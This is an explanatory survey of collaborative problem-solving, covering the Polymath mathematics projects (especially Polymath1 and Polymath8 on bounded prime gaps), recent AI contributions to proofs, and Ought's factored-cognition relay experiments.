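On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a proof. It covered boards of every width, not just width three, which Gowers called a huge surprise because the larger cases had been much harder in related problems. The proof also gave the first estimate of how many dimensions are enough, though the numbers are enormous. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) gives a bound that grows far more slowly for wide boards.

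### How many people took part

Published counts for Polymath1, as the project became known, range from about 800 to 1,228 comments and from 23 to 39 contributors. The counts differ mostly because they cover different periods and discussions. In his introduction, Nielsen counts about 800 mathematical comments by 27 people up to the announcement on 10 March. Ten days later, he counted more than 1,000 across the two blogs and found that the project's timeline credited 23 people with notable contributions. The largest figures, 1,228 and 39, come from the data that Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed two years later.

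All these figures overstate how many people worked on the proof throughout. Rehmeyer reports that the group narrowed to about six once it had found a productive approach, because following the whole argument took sustained effort. Boris Bukh made important early contributions but stopped after a few days, partly because he felt he was duplicating other people's work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but wrote that the number had settled to a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

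Many comments also produced no useful result. In *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History*, Varshney (2012) used Cranshaw and Kittur's reconstruction of which comments referred to which. The largest connected set contained 299 of the 1,228 comments, about a quarter.

### Leaders and occasional contributors

*The Polymath Project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. Gowers and Tao wrote the most and were among the most highly rated contributors. Academic seniority did not determine how much a person's comments mattered, and some people who posted only a few comments had a large effect on the proof.

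This is evidence that occasional contributors helped, but not that the proof depended on them. If Dyer had not joined, another participant might have had the same idea a day later, and there is no way to test this.

Cranshaw and Kittur also concluded that leadership was important. Gowers or Tao summarised each discussion after about 100 comments and turned loose ideas into precise statements. Cranshaw suggested that their fame also drew people in, since graduate students rarely get to work with two Fields medallists. Tao thought a project needs somebody willing to spend the time to keep the discussion organised and coherent, but he disagreed that this person must be a leading mathematician.

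The organiser may need mathematical judgment too. Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’*, a sociological study of the blogs, found that people had trouble picking out the productive ideas among more than 20 posts a day. Gowers and Tao largely solved this by commenting often on what looked promising. They could do this because they were excellent mathematicians, so it is hard to separate their organising from their work on the proof.

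Later research suggests that this judgment is difficult, a problem that Hong and Page's searchers on a ring never face. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether people could identify the comments that participants had marked as highlights. Graduate students in applied mathematics did about as well as a computer program that used features such as a comment's wording. The program did better than chance, but this task was harder for it than telling research discussions from discussions of competition problems.

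### Sixteen projects

Polymath1 was the first of a series. A 2022 statistical study counts sixteen projects, six of which led to peer-reviewed papers, while Inverse's *Dream Teams* gives only three. The 2022 study analysed five projects with papers (1, 4, 5, 8 and 15), and the Polymath wiki lists published results for a sixth, Polymath14.

| Project | Start | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 2009 | Elementary proof of a case of density Hales–Jewett | Proved the whole theorem |
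| Polymath4 | 2009 | Fast way to find large primes without relying on chance | Partial results |
| Polymath5 | 2010 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Partial results, which Tao used to solve it in 2015 |
| Polymath8 | 2013 | Better bounds on gaps between primes | Better bounds |
| Polymath14 | 2017 | Classify certain measures of length on groups | Solved in five days |
| Polymath15 | 2018 | Better upper bound on a constant from number theory | Better bound |

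Polymath4 and Polymath5 published useful results without solving their problems. Polymath8 and Polymath15 aimed to improve a numerical bound, so any improvement counted as success. Only Polymath1 and Polymath14 fully settled a question the organisers had posed at the start.

Most of the other ten projects faded away. The wiki lists a proposal date but no launch date for three of them. Participants tried to relaunch Polymath2 in 2010, a year after it began. Polymath11 spent a year on Frankl's union-closed conjecture and closed in January 2017 without a proof. Rehmeyer reports that some early projects stopped when people ran out of ideas, as most mathematical projects do. Barany thought later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether organisers and contributors kept taking part.

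One mathematician and one small team later made progress on two problems where these groups had stalled. Frankl conjectured that if a finite collection of sets contains the union of any two of its sets, some element appears in at least half of them. In 2022 Justin Gilmer, working alone, proved that some element appears in at least 1% of the sets, the first proof for any fixed percentage. In 2019 a team of four made a breakthrough on the sunflower problem, the subject of Polymath10.

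This doesn't show that small teams are better. They had several more years of published research to draw on, and many other individuals and small teams must have tried these problems and failed without leaving a public record. Because such failures go unrecorded, we don't know how often ordinary collaborations give up on equally hard problems, so we can't say whether six papers from sixteen attempts is a good rate.

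The format has also inspired programmes for less experienced mathematicians. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes one launched in 2016 by MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students, and the online school Art of Problem Solving. Each year participants discuss a few unsolved problems that the organisers chose for being approachable.

### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Polymath5 shows most clearly how a group's partial results can help one of its members. Paul Erdős had asked a question about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step length d, one can take every d-th term and keep a running total. Erdős asked whether there is a sequence for which these totals stay within one fixed limit for every d.

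The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... fails because every second term is −1, so the total for d = 2 falls without limit. More carefully chosen sequences can last longer, but if the totals must stay between −1 and 1, the longest has 11 terms. With a limit of 2, Polymath5 found a sequence of 1,124 terms, so trying examples was not going to settle the question.

Participants reduced the problem to sequences with a special structure, in which the term at position 6, for example, is the product of the terms at positions 2 and 3. But they could not rule out all such sequences, and they had stopped working on it by the end of 2012. In September 2015 Uwe Stroinski suggested in a comment on Tao's blog that the problem might be connected to recent work in number theory. Tao followed up the suggestion and solved the problem that month, proving that no sequence can keep the totals within a fixed limit.

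Tao's proof has three main ingredients. Polymath5 had supplied two of them, the reduction to structured sequences and an argument that deals with the most difficult of those sequences. The third was a theorem that Tao had recently proved, building on work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł.

Polymath5 failed to solve a problem that one of its members, Tao, later solved using the group's results and a decisive hint from someone else. The episode supports the claim that people can build on each other's partial solutions over several years. It doesn't show that the group could do more than Tao, because he proved the missing theorem himself.

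### Olympiad problems

Between 2009 and 2012, volunteers also took part in four "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. These problems are difficult, but solvers need no advanced mathematics and know that a solution exists. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, call this the main difference from the research projects.

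All four groups solved their problems, two of them on the day they started. Kloumann and colleagues found that the work was spread more evenly among participants than in the research projects. This may be because newcomers can contribute more easily to a problem they can understand in a few minutes.

But Olympiad contestants work alone, with four and a half hours for three problems. Only three of the more than 500 contestants fully solved the problem that the 2009 group chose, so only the best could solve it under those conditions. These projects show that an open group can reliably reach the level of a very gifted individual, which it can do simply by including one.

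### Did Polymath1 beat its best member?

Polymath1 had no comparison group. Its members included two Fields medallists, and nobody of similar ability worked alone on the same problem for the same time. Gowers had tried his original approach alone without success, but this is weak evidence that he needed the group, because the group succeeded with a different approach that he might also have found with more time.

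Gowers believed the group had made a large difference. He compared ordinary research to pushing a car and the project to driving one. He explained that a person working alone may explore an idea in great detail before discovering why it fails, whereas somebody in a large group may see the reason quickly. He also found that reading the discussion gave him ideas he would not otherwise have had.

Gowers told Rehmeyer that he wasn't sure he believed in the original idea of a "super-brain". He also found that just writing a blog post about a problem often gave him new ideas. He thought that a "monomath" project, in which one person writes to himself, could be better than working in private, though not as good as a group. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from explaining ideas in writing, which a person can do alone.

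Other participants were divided too. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist, told Rehmeyer that he had to think for four or five hours a day to make even a minor suggestion. Gil Kalai, a mathematician in Jerusalem, was both sceptical and enthusiastic at the start and remained so afterwards, though he considered the success substantial evidence. According to Barany, Kalai and Tao suggested that the project differed little in principle from ordinary mathematical research.

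O'Donnell's estimate implies that the proof took roughly 888 to 1,110 hours of work, if six people each worked four or five hours a day for 37 days. One person working 40 hours a week would need 22 to 28 weeks to do the same. Many mathematicians would think it possible that Gowers or Tao could have found an elementary proof alone in half a year of full-time work, and the project provides no way to rule that out.

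Polymath1 probably found its proof faster than its best member would have alone. Even if it did, that doesn't show that the group used labour more efficiently, or that it proved something none of its members could have proved alone.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, ten years before Polymath1, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the opposing side. More than 50,000 people took part, far more than in Polymath1. The World Team voted on each move, usually with a day to decide, and four young experts recommended moves.

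One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the team's unofficial coordinator. She collected suggestions from the online discussion and maintained a public analysis tree, a record of possible moves and the best replies to them. In an early post about Polymath1, Nielsen described this tree as a key reference point for the team's decisions. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

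Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. Krush was a strong player, but far below his level, and she would probably have lost much sooner in an ordinary game. The team may therefore have played better than any of its regular members could have. However, it also had chess programs and a day to consider each move. A single game, especially one the group lost, is also little evidence.

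Newcomers could join the chess game more easily than Polymath1. As Nielsen points out, only the current position matters in chess, so someone could join at move 30 without studying the first 29. A newcomer to Polymath1 had to read hundreds of comments to understand what the group was trying to do. This may be why thousands of people could help choose a chess move while only about six stayed to finish the proof.

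### Combining strangers' work without trust

Gowers hoped that later projects could solve this problem with a "proof-discovery tree", a set of web pages that would divide the main question into smaller and smaller ones. Rehmeyer quotes his "ultimate fantasy", in which everybody works on local questions, nobody takes a global view, and a computer automatically checks whether the whole tree has succeeded.

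The Equational Theories Project came close to this for one kind of problem. Tao launched it in September 2024 to study 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, where ∘ is any way of combining two things. Participants had to determine whether each law implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

A counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z), because averaging two numbers obeys only the first. The order of the two numbers doesn't affect their average, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

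Participants wrote their proofs and counterexamples in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In Polymath1, somebody with enough expertise had to read each argument before others could safely build on it. Once Lean accepted a proof, an amateur's was as reliable as Tao's, and others could use the result without understanding the proof or knowing who wrote it. By April 2025 participants had answered all 22 million questions, many with the help of automatic theorem provers.

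No individual could have answered so many questions by hand, but many manageable tasks are different from one task that is too hard for anybody. The project split naturally into separate questions, which is the kind of problem Gowers had set aside in 2009. Lean removes the need to trust a contributor's proof, but it can't determine which of several unfinished approaches is worth pursuing, so a group still needs people like Gowers and Tao who can judge where a discussion should go next.

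AI has begun to take over some of the work that made a crowd useful. Gowers had hoped that somebody in a large group would recognise when a question already had an answer, and a mathematician can now use a model to find out. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a study by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke of Erdős's problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected more than 1,100 of them in an online index, which has led to many collaborations. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the index did not list as solved, and notable partial progress on ten others.

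AI systems can now write complete proofs for research problems, including versions that Lean can check. A collaboration can accept such a proof on the same terms as one from a stranger. But a new Polymath project would now have to do better than its strongest member working with AI, who has quick access to much of the knowledge and checking that a crowd could provide in 2009.

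## Polymath8: a group and two individuals on the same problem

Polymath8, which began in 2013, came closer than Polymath1 to having a comparison group, because mathematicians working alone made two of the main advances on the same problem.

The problem is related to the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A weaker claim is that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed number H. Until 2013 nobody had proved this for any H without assuming an unproved conjecture. That May, Yitang Zhang proved it for H = 70,000,000. He had worked alone and had published little in the field for over a decade, as Terence Tao recalls in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' accounts.

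### The three parts of Zhang's argument

Zhang looked for primes in patterns of numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, which mathematicians write as (0, 2, 6). Some patterns, such as (0, 2, 4), are useless. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, so all three are prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its numbers miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. Dividing 0, 2 and 4 by 3 leaves remainders 0, 2 and 1, so (0, 2, 4) is not admissible. Dividing 0, 2 and 6 by 3 leaves 0, 2 and 0, which misses 1. The pattern (0, 2, 6) also misses a remainder for every other prime, so it is admissible.

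If an admissible pattern contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of n, then infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than the pattern's width. To show that a pattern does this, mathematicians give each n a larger weight when the numbers in the pattern look likely to be prime. They then calculate the weighted average number of primes in the pattern. If the average is more than 1, some n must give at least two primes.

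Zhang's argument had three linked parts:

- The first was an estimate of how evenly primes are distributed. On division by 10, for example, about a quarter of primes leave each of the remainders 1, 3, 7 and 9. An older result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, guarantees this kind of evenness, on average, for divisors up to about the square root of the primes in question. For primes near 10^100, that means divisors up to about 10^50, or an exponent of 1/2. With the weights then in use, the average number of primes could approach twice the exponent but not exceed it, so an exponent of 1/2 was just too small. Zhang proved an estimate with an exponent of 1/2 + 1/584, for divisors that have only small prime factors.
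- The second was k, how many numbers the pattern needs before the average passes 1. A larger exponent allows a smaller k. Zhang's exponent was barely above 1/2, and he used k = 3,500,000.
- The third was the width of an admissible pattern of k numbers. Zhang used k consecutive primes, all larger than k, which always form an admissible pattern. For k = 3, the primes 5, 7 and 11 give (0, 2, 6). For k = 3,500,000, he could keep the width below 70,000,000.

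### From 70,000,000 to 4,680

Zhang wrote that his bound was "not optimal" and left the best value as an open problem. Within about three weeks, Mark Lewko, Trudgian and Scott Morrison had each made small improvements, and others were adding more in the comments on Morrison's blog. Tao joined, planning to spend only a few minutes on it. The participants soon agreed to turn the discussion into the eighth Polymath project, which Tao organised.

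| Improvement | k | H |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Narrower block of primes (Morrison) | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First adjustments to k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better weights | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Better constants, using a preprint by Janos Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| Position at the end of June 2013 | under 1,000 | under 7,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

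Each of the three parts of the argument got its own discussion. The distribution estimate had three components, so by mid-June there were five loosely connected teams. Tao compared this arrangement to a factory production line. When one team improved a distribution estimate, the next worked out a smaller k, and the last looked for the narrowest admissible pattern of that size. For several weeks they lowered H almost daily. They later automated the last steps, using a few lines of code to compute a new k from a better estimate and a database to look up the narrowest known pattern of that size.

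This division let people help without following the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland, an expert in computation, joined because finding narrow patterns was a self-contained problem. Wouter Castryck worked on the same part and admitted he had not grasped every detail of the rest. The group's combined paper ran to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's. Tao noted that no participant had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

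The project had perhaps one or two dozen active participants, and some of the most important contributions came from specialists who had not been involved at the start. Four of these specialists, including Emmanuel Kowalski and Philippe Michel, had found a simpler and stronger version of one of Zhang's estimates. Michel thought that without the project they would probably never have published such a technical improvement, and would have forgotten it. The group also saved time by including people who knew the literature. Soon after the group found the best weights of a certain kind, somebody pointed out that other mathematicians had already worked them out.

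In the first week of June, Pintz, working alone, optimised all the constants in Zhang's paper and beat the group's record. The group checked his preprint within a day or two, corrected some arithmetic errors and used it. An expert working alone could therefore keep up with the group in its first days, but by the end of June the group had reduced H by another factor of 40.

### Maynard's bound of 600

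In late October 2013, while the group was proofreading its paper, James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he quickly lowered to 600. He had read several of the group's posts while studying Zhang's proof but had not taken part, and he had tried to avoid work close enough to compete with the group's. One day he went back to ideas from several months earlier for changing the weights and realised he could overcome the obstacles that had stopped him.

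The earlier weights depended on the divisors of the product of all the numbers in the pattern, while Maynard's depended on the divisors of each number separately, which gave him far more weights to choose from. With the best weights, the average number of primes keeps growing as the pattern gets longer, even with an exponent of 1/2, so he didn't need Zhang's distribution estimate, the hardest part of the original proof. He could also show that three, four or any other number of primes occur within a fixed distance of each other infinitely often, which the earlier methods could not do even for three. Green (2014), in the lecture notes *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls Maynard's argument a much simpler proof of Zhang's result.

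Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, though without Maynard's exact numbers. Maynard and the group agreed to publish separately and then work together.

Maynard's bound made part of the group's paper obsolete. The published version, *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (Polymath, 2014), contains only the distribution estimate, with exponent 1/2 + 7/300. For primes near 10^100, Zhang had raised the limit on divisors from 10^50 to about 10^50.2, and the group raised it to about 10^52.3.

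### From 600 to 246

The group, now including Maynard, hoped to combine his weights with its own distribution estimate. This didn't work for pairs of primes. Stadlmann (2026) explains in *Bounded gaps between primes* that the estimate applied only to certain divisors, and that the group lost more from this restriction than it gained from the larger exponent. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014), which reports the second phase, therefore uses only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem to prove its bound of 246 for pairs. The combination did help with clusters of three or more primes.

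Most of the improvement from 600 to 246 came from better computation. Maynard had found his weights by testing polynomials on a computer, and he knew that better ones existed. The group made his program faster and ran it on more powerful machines. The table below shows the average number of primes the group could guarantee, calculated from values in *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026). The last column assumes the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which would raise the exponent from 1/2 to almost 1.

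| Numbers in the pattern | Narrowest width | Average number of primes | Average if the conjecture is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.004 |
| 50 | 246 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| 54 | 270 | 1.001 | 2.001 |

Without the conjecture, the average first exceeds 1 with 54 numbers, so better computation alone lowered the bound from 600 to 270. With the conjecture, five numbers are enough, which gives the bound of 12 that Maynard had already proved under that assumption.

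To improve on the bound of 12, the group needed the average for a pattern of four numbers to pass 1. For weeks it rose only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.97 and then 0.98. The participants then found what they called the epsilon trick, which allowed a wider choice of weights but made the average harder to raise. The average reached 1.009, which gave a bound of 8, though the group had to assume a stronger conjecture. Further refinements raised the average for a pattern of three numbers above 1 and lowered the bound to 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). Without any conjecture, the same trick reduced the pattern needed from 54 numbers to 50, and the bound from 270 to 246.

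### Time, credit and mistakes

The project took more time than many participants expected. Sutherland gave it most of a summer and delayed other work, and Tao shelved a long-term project. Nobody reported total hours. If 12 people had each worked ten hours a week for the first three months, they would have spent about 1,560 hours, or nine months of full-time work for one person. The group's speed is therefore no evidence that it used labour efficiently.

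The risk was greatest for people without permanent jobs. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor without tenure, accepted that his work on the project might not count towards it. The group published under a pseudonym, and outsiders could not easily tell a co-author from someone who had posted a few comments. Maynard had no permanent position either, and he deliberately continued with other projects.

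Participants also had to make their mistakes in public. Gergely Harcos posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false. But Maynard thought his own half-formed ideas were probably more useful to the group than finished ones would have been a few days later.

Dividing the work also made errors harder to catch. Kowalski checked the first paper line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, though the referees found a few more. He thought a paper of this length could have serious errors if its authors worked separately and had no strong leader. Computers can now do some of this checking. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton, describes how the AI system AxiomProver produced proofs about bounded prime gaps in Lean.

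### The bound in 2026

The bound of 246 lasted twelve years. On 31 August 2026 Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240, the width of the narrowest admissible pattern of 49 numbers. She had found a way to use the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and Zhang-type estimates together, which the group had been unable to do for pairs of primes. Lewulis notes that Hanxin Zhang reported the same bound at about the same time. Stadlmann considered 240 a proof of concept and expected more time and computing power to lower it further.

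AI systems lowered the bound much further within days. Charton, Hong and colleagues at the company Axiom Math built on Stadlmann's work to reach 212 in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*. Anthropic announced 188 and OpenAI 186. Han (2026) interviewed Weijie Su, the statistician at OpenAI who obtained 186, in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. Su had started on 15 August with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, and they had reached 186 before Stadlmann's paper appeared. He expected other people or AI systems to improve on 186 soon. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that GPT-6 Astra wrote when prompted by Romyar Sharifi, followed on 4 September, so the bound at the end of 2026 is 182 or lower.

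These results also give us reason to value the first phase of Polymath8 more highly. Its distribution estimate did not contribute to the bound of 246, but Stadlmann's proof relies on variations of it. Su's bound of 186 relies partly on triple dense divisibility, a condition on how numbers factorise. The group defined the general form of this condition in 2014, when it extended its estimate to more divisors.

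### Did the group only optimise?

It seems that individuals supplied the two main ideas and the group worked out their consequences. Zhang proved that a bound existed, and Maynard found much better weights. The group then lowered both of their bounds, probably faster than one person could have, and improved Maynard's bounds for larger clusters of primes. Stadlmann's result fits the same pattern.

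The size of each reduction is a poor measure of who contributed most. The group's first phase divided the bound by about 15,000, while Maynard divided it by about 8. But Zhang had not tried to make his bound small, so much of the group's reduction came from slack he had left in the proof.

The group was also more thorough with some bounds than with others. For pairs of primes, Lewulis tested a new family of weights in 2026 and found that, without the epsilon trick, they still needed a pattern of 54 numbers. For three primes, the same family lowered the group's bound from 398,130 to 31,140, and another preprint reached 20,370. Lewulis had help from AI models that did not exist in 2014, but participants had followed the bound for pairs closely and may have put less effort into bounds that attracted less attention.

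But the group did more than optimise. The epsilon trick was a new method, and the second paper contains several new theorems. The group proved that sieve methods of the kind used in all these proofs cannot on their own lower the bound below 6. It also proved that the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture implies at least one of two results: there are infinitely many twin primes, or every sufficiently large even number is within 2 of a sum of two primes. The first is the twin prime conjecture, and the second is nearly Goldbach's conjecture. These theorems build on earlier ideas by Maynard and Atle Selberg, but Maynard's own idea was also a modification of earlier weights, so the difference between a new idea and an improvement is partly a matter of degree.

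Tao's role also makes the comparison less clear. He led the group and found Maynard's main idea independently, so the group would probably have had the idea soon even if Maynard had never published. Tao apparently reached it through his own work rather than the group's discussion, but he had spent months explaining the older weights to the other participants and answering their comments. Nobody can say whether this helped or delayed him. The group had also set out to understand and improve Zhang's argument, so its failure to replace that argument in the first few months is only weak evidence that groups can't produce such ideas.

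We also don't know that the group achieved anything its best member could not have. The first phase is the strongest candidate, because it combined specialist knowledge that no single participant had at the start. But Tao learned some of the unfamiliar mathematics along the way, and Kowalski could check the whole proof once it was written, so one of them might have done it all alone with a few more years.

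This comparison favours the individuals because we chose Zhang and Maynard after they had succeeded, just as an experimenter might pick the best member of a nominal group after seeing the scores. Many other mathematicians had thought about gaps between primes without finding either idea, and there was only one Polymath group. If each of 200 people working alone had a 1% chance of a breakthrough, we would expect two breakthroughs. A single group with a 10% chance would probably produce none, even though it would be ten times as likely to succeed as any one of them.

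The problem was also unusually suitable for a group. Sutherland pointed out that it was famous enough to attract participants, everyone could measure progress by a single number, it split into nearly independent parts, and Tao could see how they fitted together. Gowers originally wanted to know whether a large group could solve problems that do not split so easily, and Polymath8 provides little evidence about those.

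## Splitting a problem among people who each see only a part

Members of an ordinary team all know what the team is trying to do. Even in Polymath8, where specialists worked on separate parts of a proof, anyone could read the whole discussion, and Tao could see how the parts fitted together. Iterated amplification may need a much more extreme division of labour, in which each worker answers a small question in a limited time and knows little or nothing about the larger problem.

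Researchers call this factored cognition, and it requires splitting the problem into self-contained pieces. If the whole task is a hard physics problem, someone should be able to do one piece without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. This is a harder test than the earlier experiments, because people who can't see the whole problem lose several advantages of working in a group. They can't recognise that somebody else has solved it, or volunteer a fact that nobody asked for. Somebody also has to decide how to split the problem before anyone knows the solution, and a poor split can leave out something essential.

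### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among people and machines, ran one of the first direct tests in late 2018. Programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

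The first player had ten minutes to read the problem and write notes and code. The next player took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check. All the players could read the original problem, and they didn't have to divide it into self-contained pieces. But reading the problem and the notes could use up most of a turn, so on a hard problem people could usually contribute only if an earlier player had left them a small, clear task.

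The players started 40 problems and solved four. Ought's final count was 103 programmers and 48 hours of work. Its earlier progress report counted 98 people, 281 turns and 47 hours.

That is 12 hours of work for each solved problem, although one of these players working alone would have needed only 20 to 90 minutes. But the 281 turns were spread over 40 problems, so each problem got about seven turns, or 70 minutes, on average. Many problems therefore got no more time than one person would have needed, with no extra time for reading other people's notes. Longer chains might have solved some of them.

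Ought's researchers concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone on problems of this kind. They had not run a controlled comparison, and they thought players might improve with practice. They also reported that some players could not have solved the problems even without splitting them, so it is hard to know whether splitting caused a given failure.

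In some chains, players did build on earlier work. They solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, each continuing from the last. On another problem, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain, of 41 players, tried to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of combined work, and Ought's researchers thought it had probably contributed to the failure. A person working alone could have made the same mistake, but would have had longer to find it than the ten minutes each player had.

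The length of a turn makes a large difference. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of useful work and each player spends eight minutes catching up. With ten-minute turns, each player adds two useful minutes, so the chain needs 30 players and five hours of labour. With 30-minute turns, three players can finish in an hour and a half. If catching up takes more than ten minutes, a chain with ten-minute turns never finishes, however many people join. Some versions of iterated amplification would give each worker up to a day, so the relay tested people under much harsher conditions than those versions would impose.

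One player recalled making the most progress when the next step was clear, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Other turns began with ten pages of notes and no obvious next step, and sometimes reading everything took the full ten-minute turn.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, relayed a harsher account from a participant. According to the participant, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work, until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Ought's researchers did not report this, and Wentworth was unsure of some details, including the length of a turn. If the story is true, some of the four successes came from one able member rather than from splitting the problem. The account doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players used each other's work.

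Ought also tried a stricter division, using reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. In each one-hour session, seven to ten people each worked on one small question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or break it into subquestions for others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, and they finished only a few. Ought's researchers believed that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, though this would only match what one person can do in ten minutes.

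### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) split up the work of checking an argument rather than solving a problem. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be either true or false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using several subclaims, each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

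Each judge saw one step at a time, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and never the review itself. They estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The experiment therefore tested whether people who each see a fragment can together reach the same verdict as someone who has read everything.

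For comparison, other judges saw only the main claim, or the main claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Full argument, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. Rejecting every claim would have given 51% correct verdicts. With a more ordinary pass mark, which required at least about three quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, 59% of the verdicts on full arguments were correct. Tossing a coin for each of the 49 claims would do at least that well about one time in eight. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to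 show that adding subclaims helped.

Ought found that judges often disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe even false claims that the expert had made up. Some of the mistakes came from the way the experiment divided the evidence. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to people in their twenties. Someone who had read the whole review could tell their age from various remarks, but no single fragment contained the answer, and the remarks were hard to condense into a short quotation.

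Other mistakes had more ordinary causes. Errors by the experts who had built the argument contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 cases where judges rejected a true claim. Judges also overlooked gaps between the subclaims and the main claim. Rebuttals could contain only quotations, so the other expert could not point out that something was missing. Ought's researchers suggested allowing written rebuttals and simplifying each step, which would require longer arguments.

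Longer arguments are harder to judge correctly, because wrongly rejecting a single step means rejecting a true claim. The arguments in this experiment had about four steps on average. If judges correctly accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will accept a sound four-step argument 66% of the time but a sound 50-step argument only 0.5% of the time. To accept the longer argument 90% of the time, they would have to be right on 99.8% of the steps. A large factored system therefore needs either very reliable workers or a way to find and correct errors, which the 41 programmers also lacked.

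### Breaking an estimate into parts together

Navajas's laboratory in Buenos Aires got better results by having people split up a problem that they can all see. The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for estimating unfamiliar quantities by breaking them into parts that are easier to guess. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups benefit from this method.

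One question was how many steps there are inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires. One group reasoned that it was about 70 metres tall, like a 20-storey building. Somebody suggested ten steps per storey, which gives 200. Another thought 15 was more realistic, which gives 300, and they settled on 250. The true number is 206.

In the first experiment, 125 groups of four discussed four such questions in online chatrooms. Groups that relied more on breaking the question into parts (the Fermi method) made somewhat smaller errors, while groups that relied more on combining their first guesses made somewhat larger ones. The correlations were weak (−0.20 and 0.16), and better reasoners might have been more likely to use the Fermi method. However, the groups that used it had not started with better individual guesses.

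In the second experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 groups to one of two instructions. Groups told to break the problem into parts (the Fermi method) made smaller errors than groups told to share and combine their first guesses. The difference was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The Fermi groups also beat 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% for the other groups. A group of four that always beat three members but never the best one would score 75%, so the 73% figure is not evidence of strong synergy.

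In the third experiment, everyone learned the Fermi method, then 80 people used it in groups of four and another 80 used it alone. Both sets of people improved on their first guesses, but those who worked in groups improved more (0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.28). Part of this advantage could come from pooling. The main tests compared the final errors of individuals, so they don't show whether four people could have done as well by using the method separately and averaging their answers.

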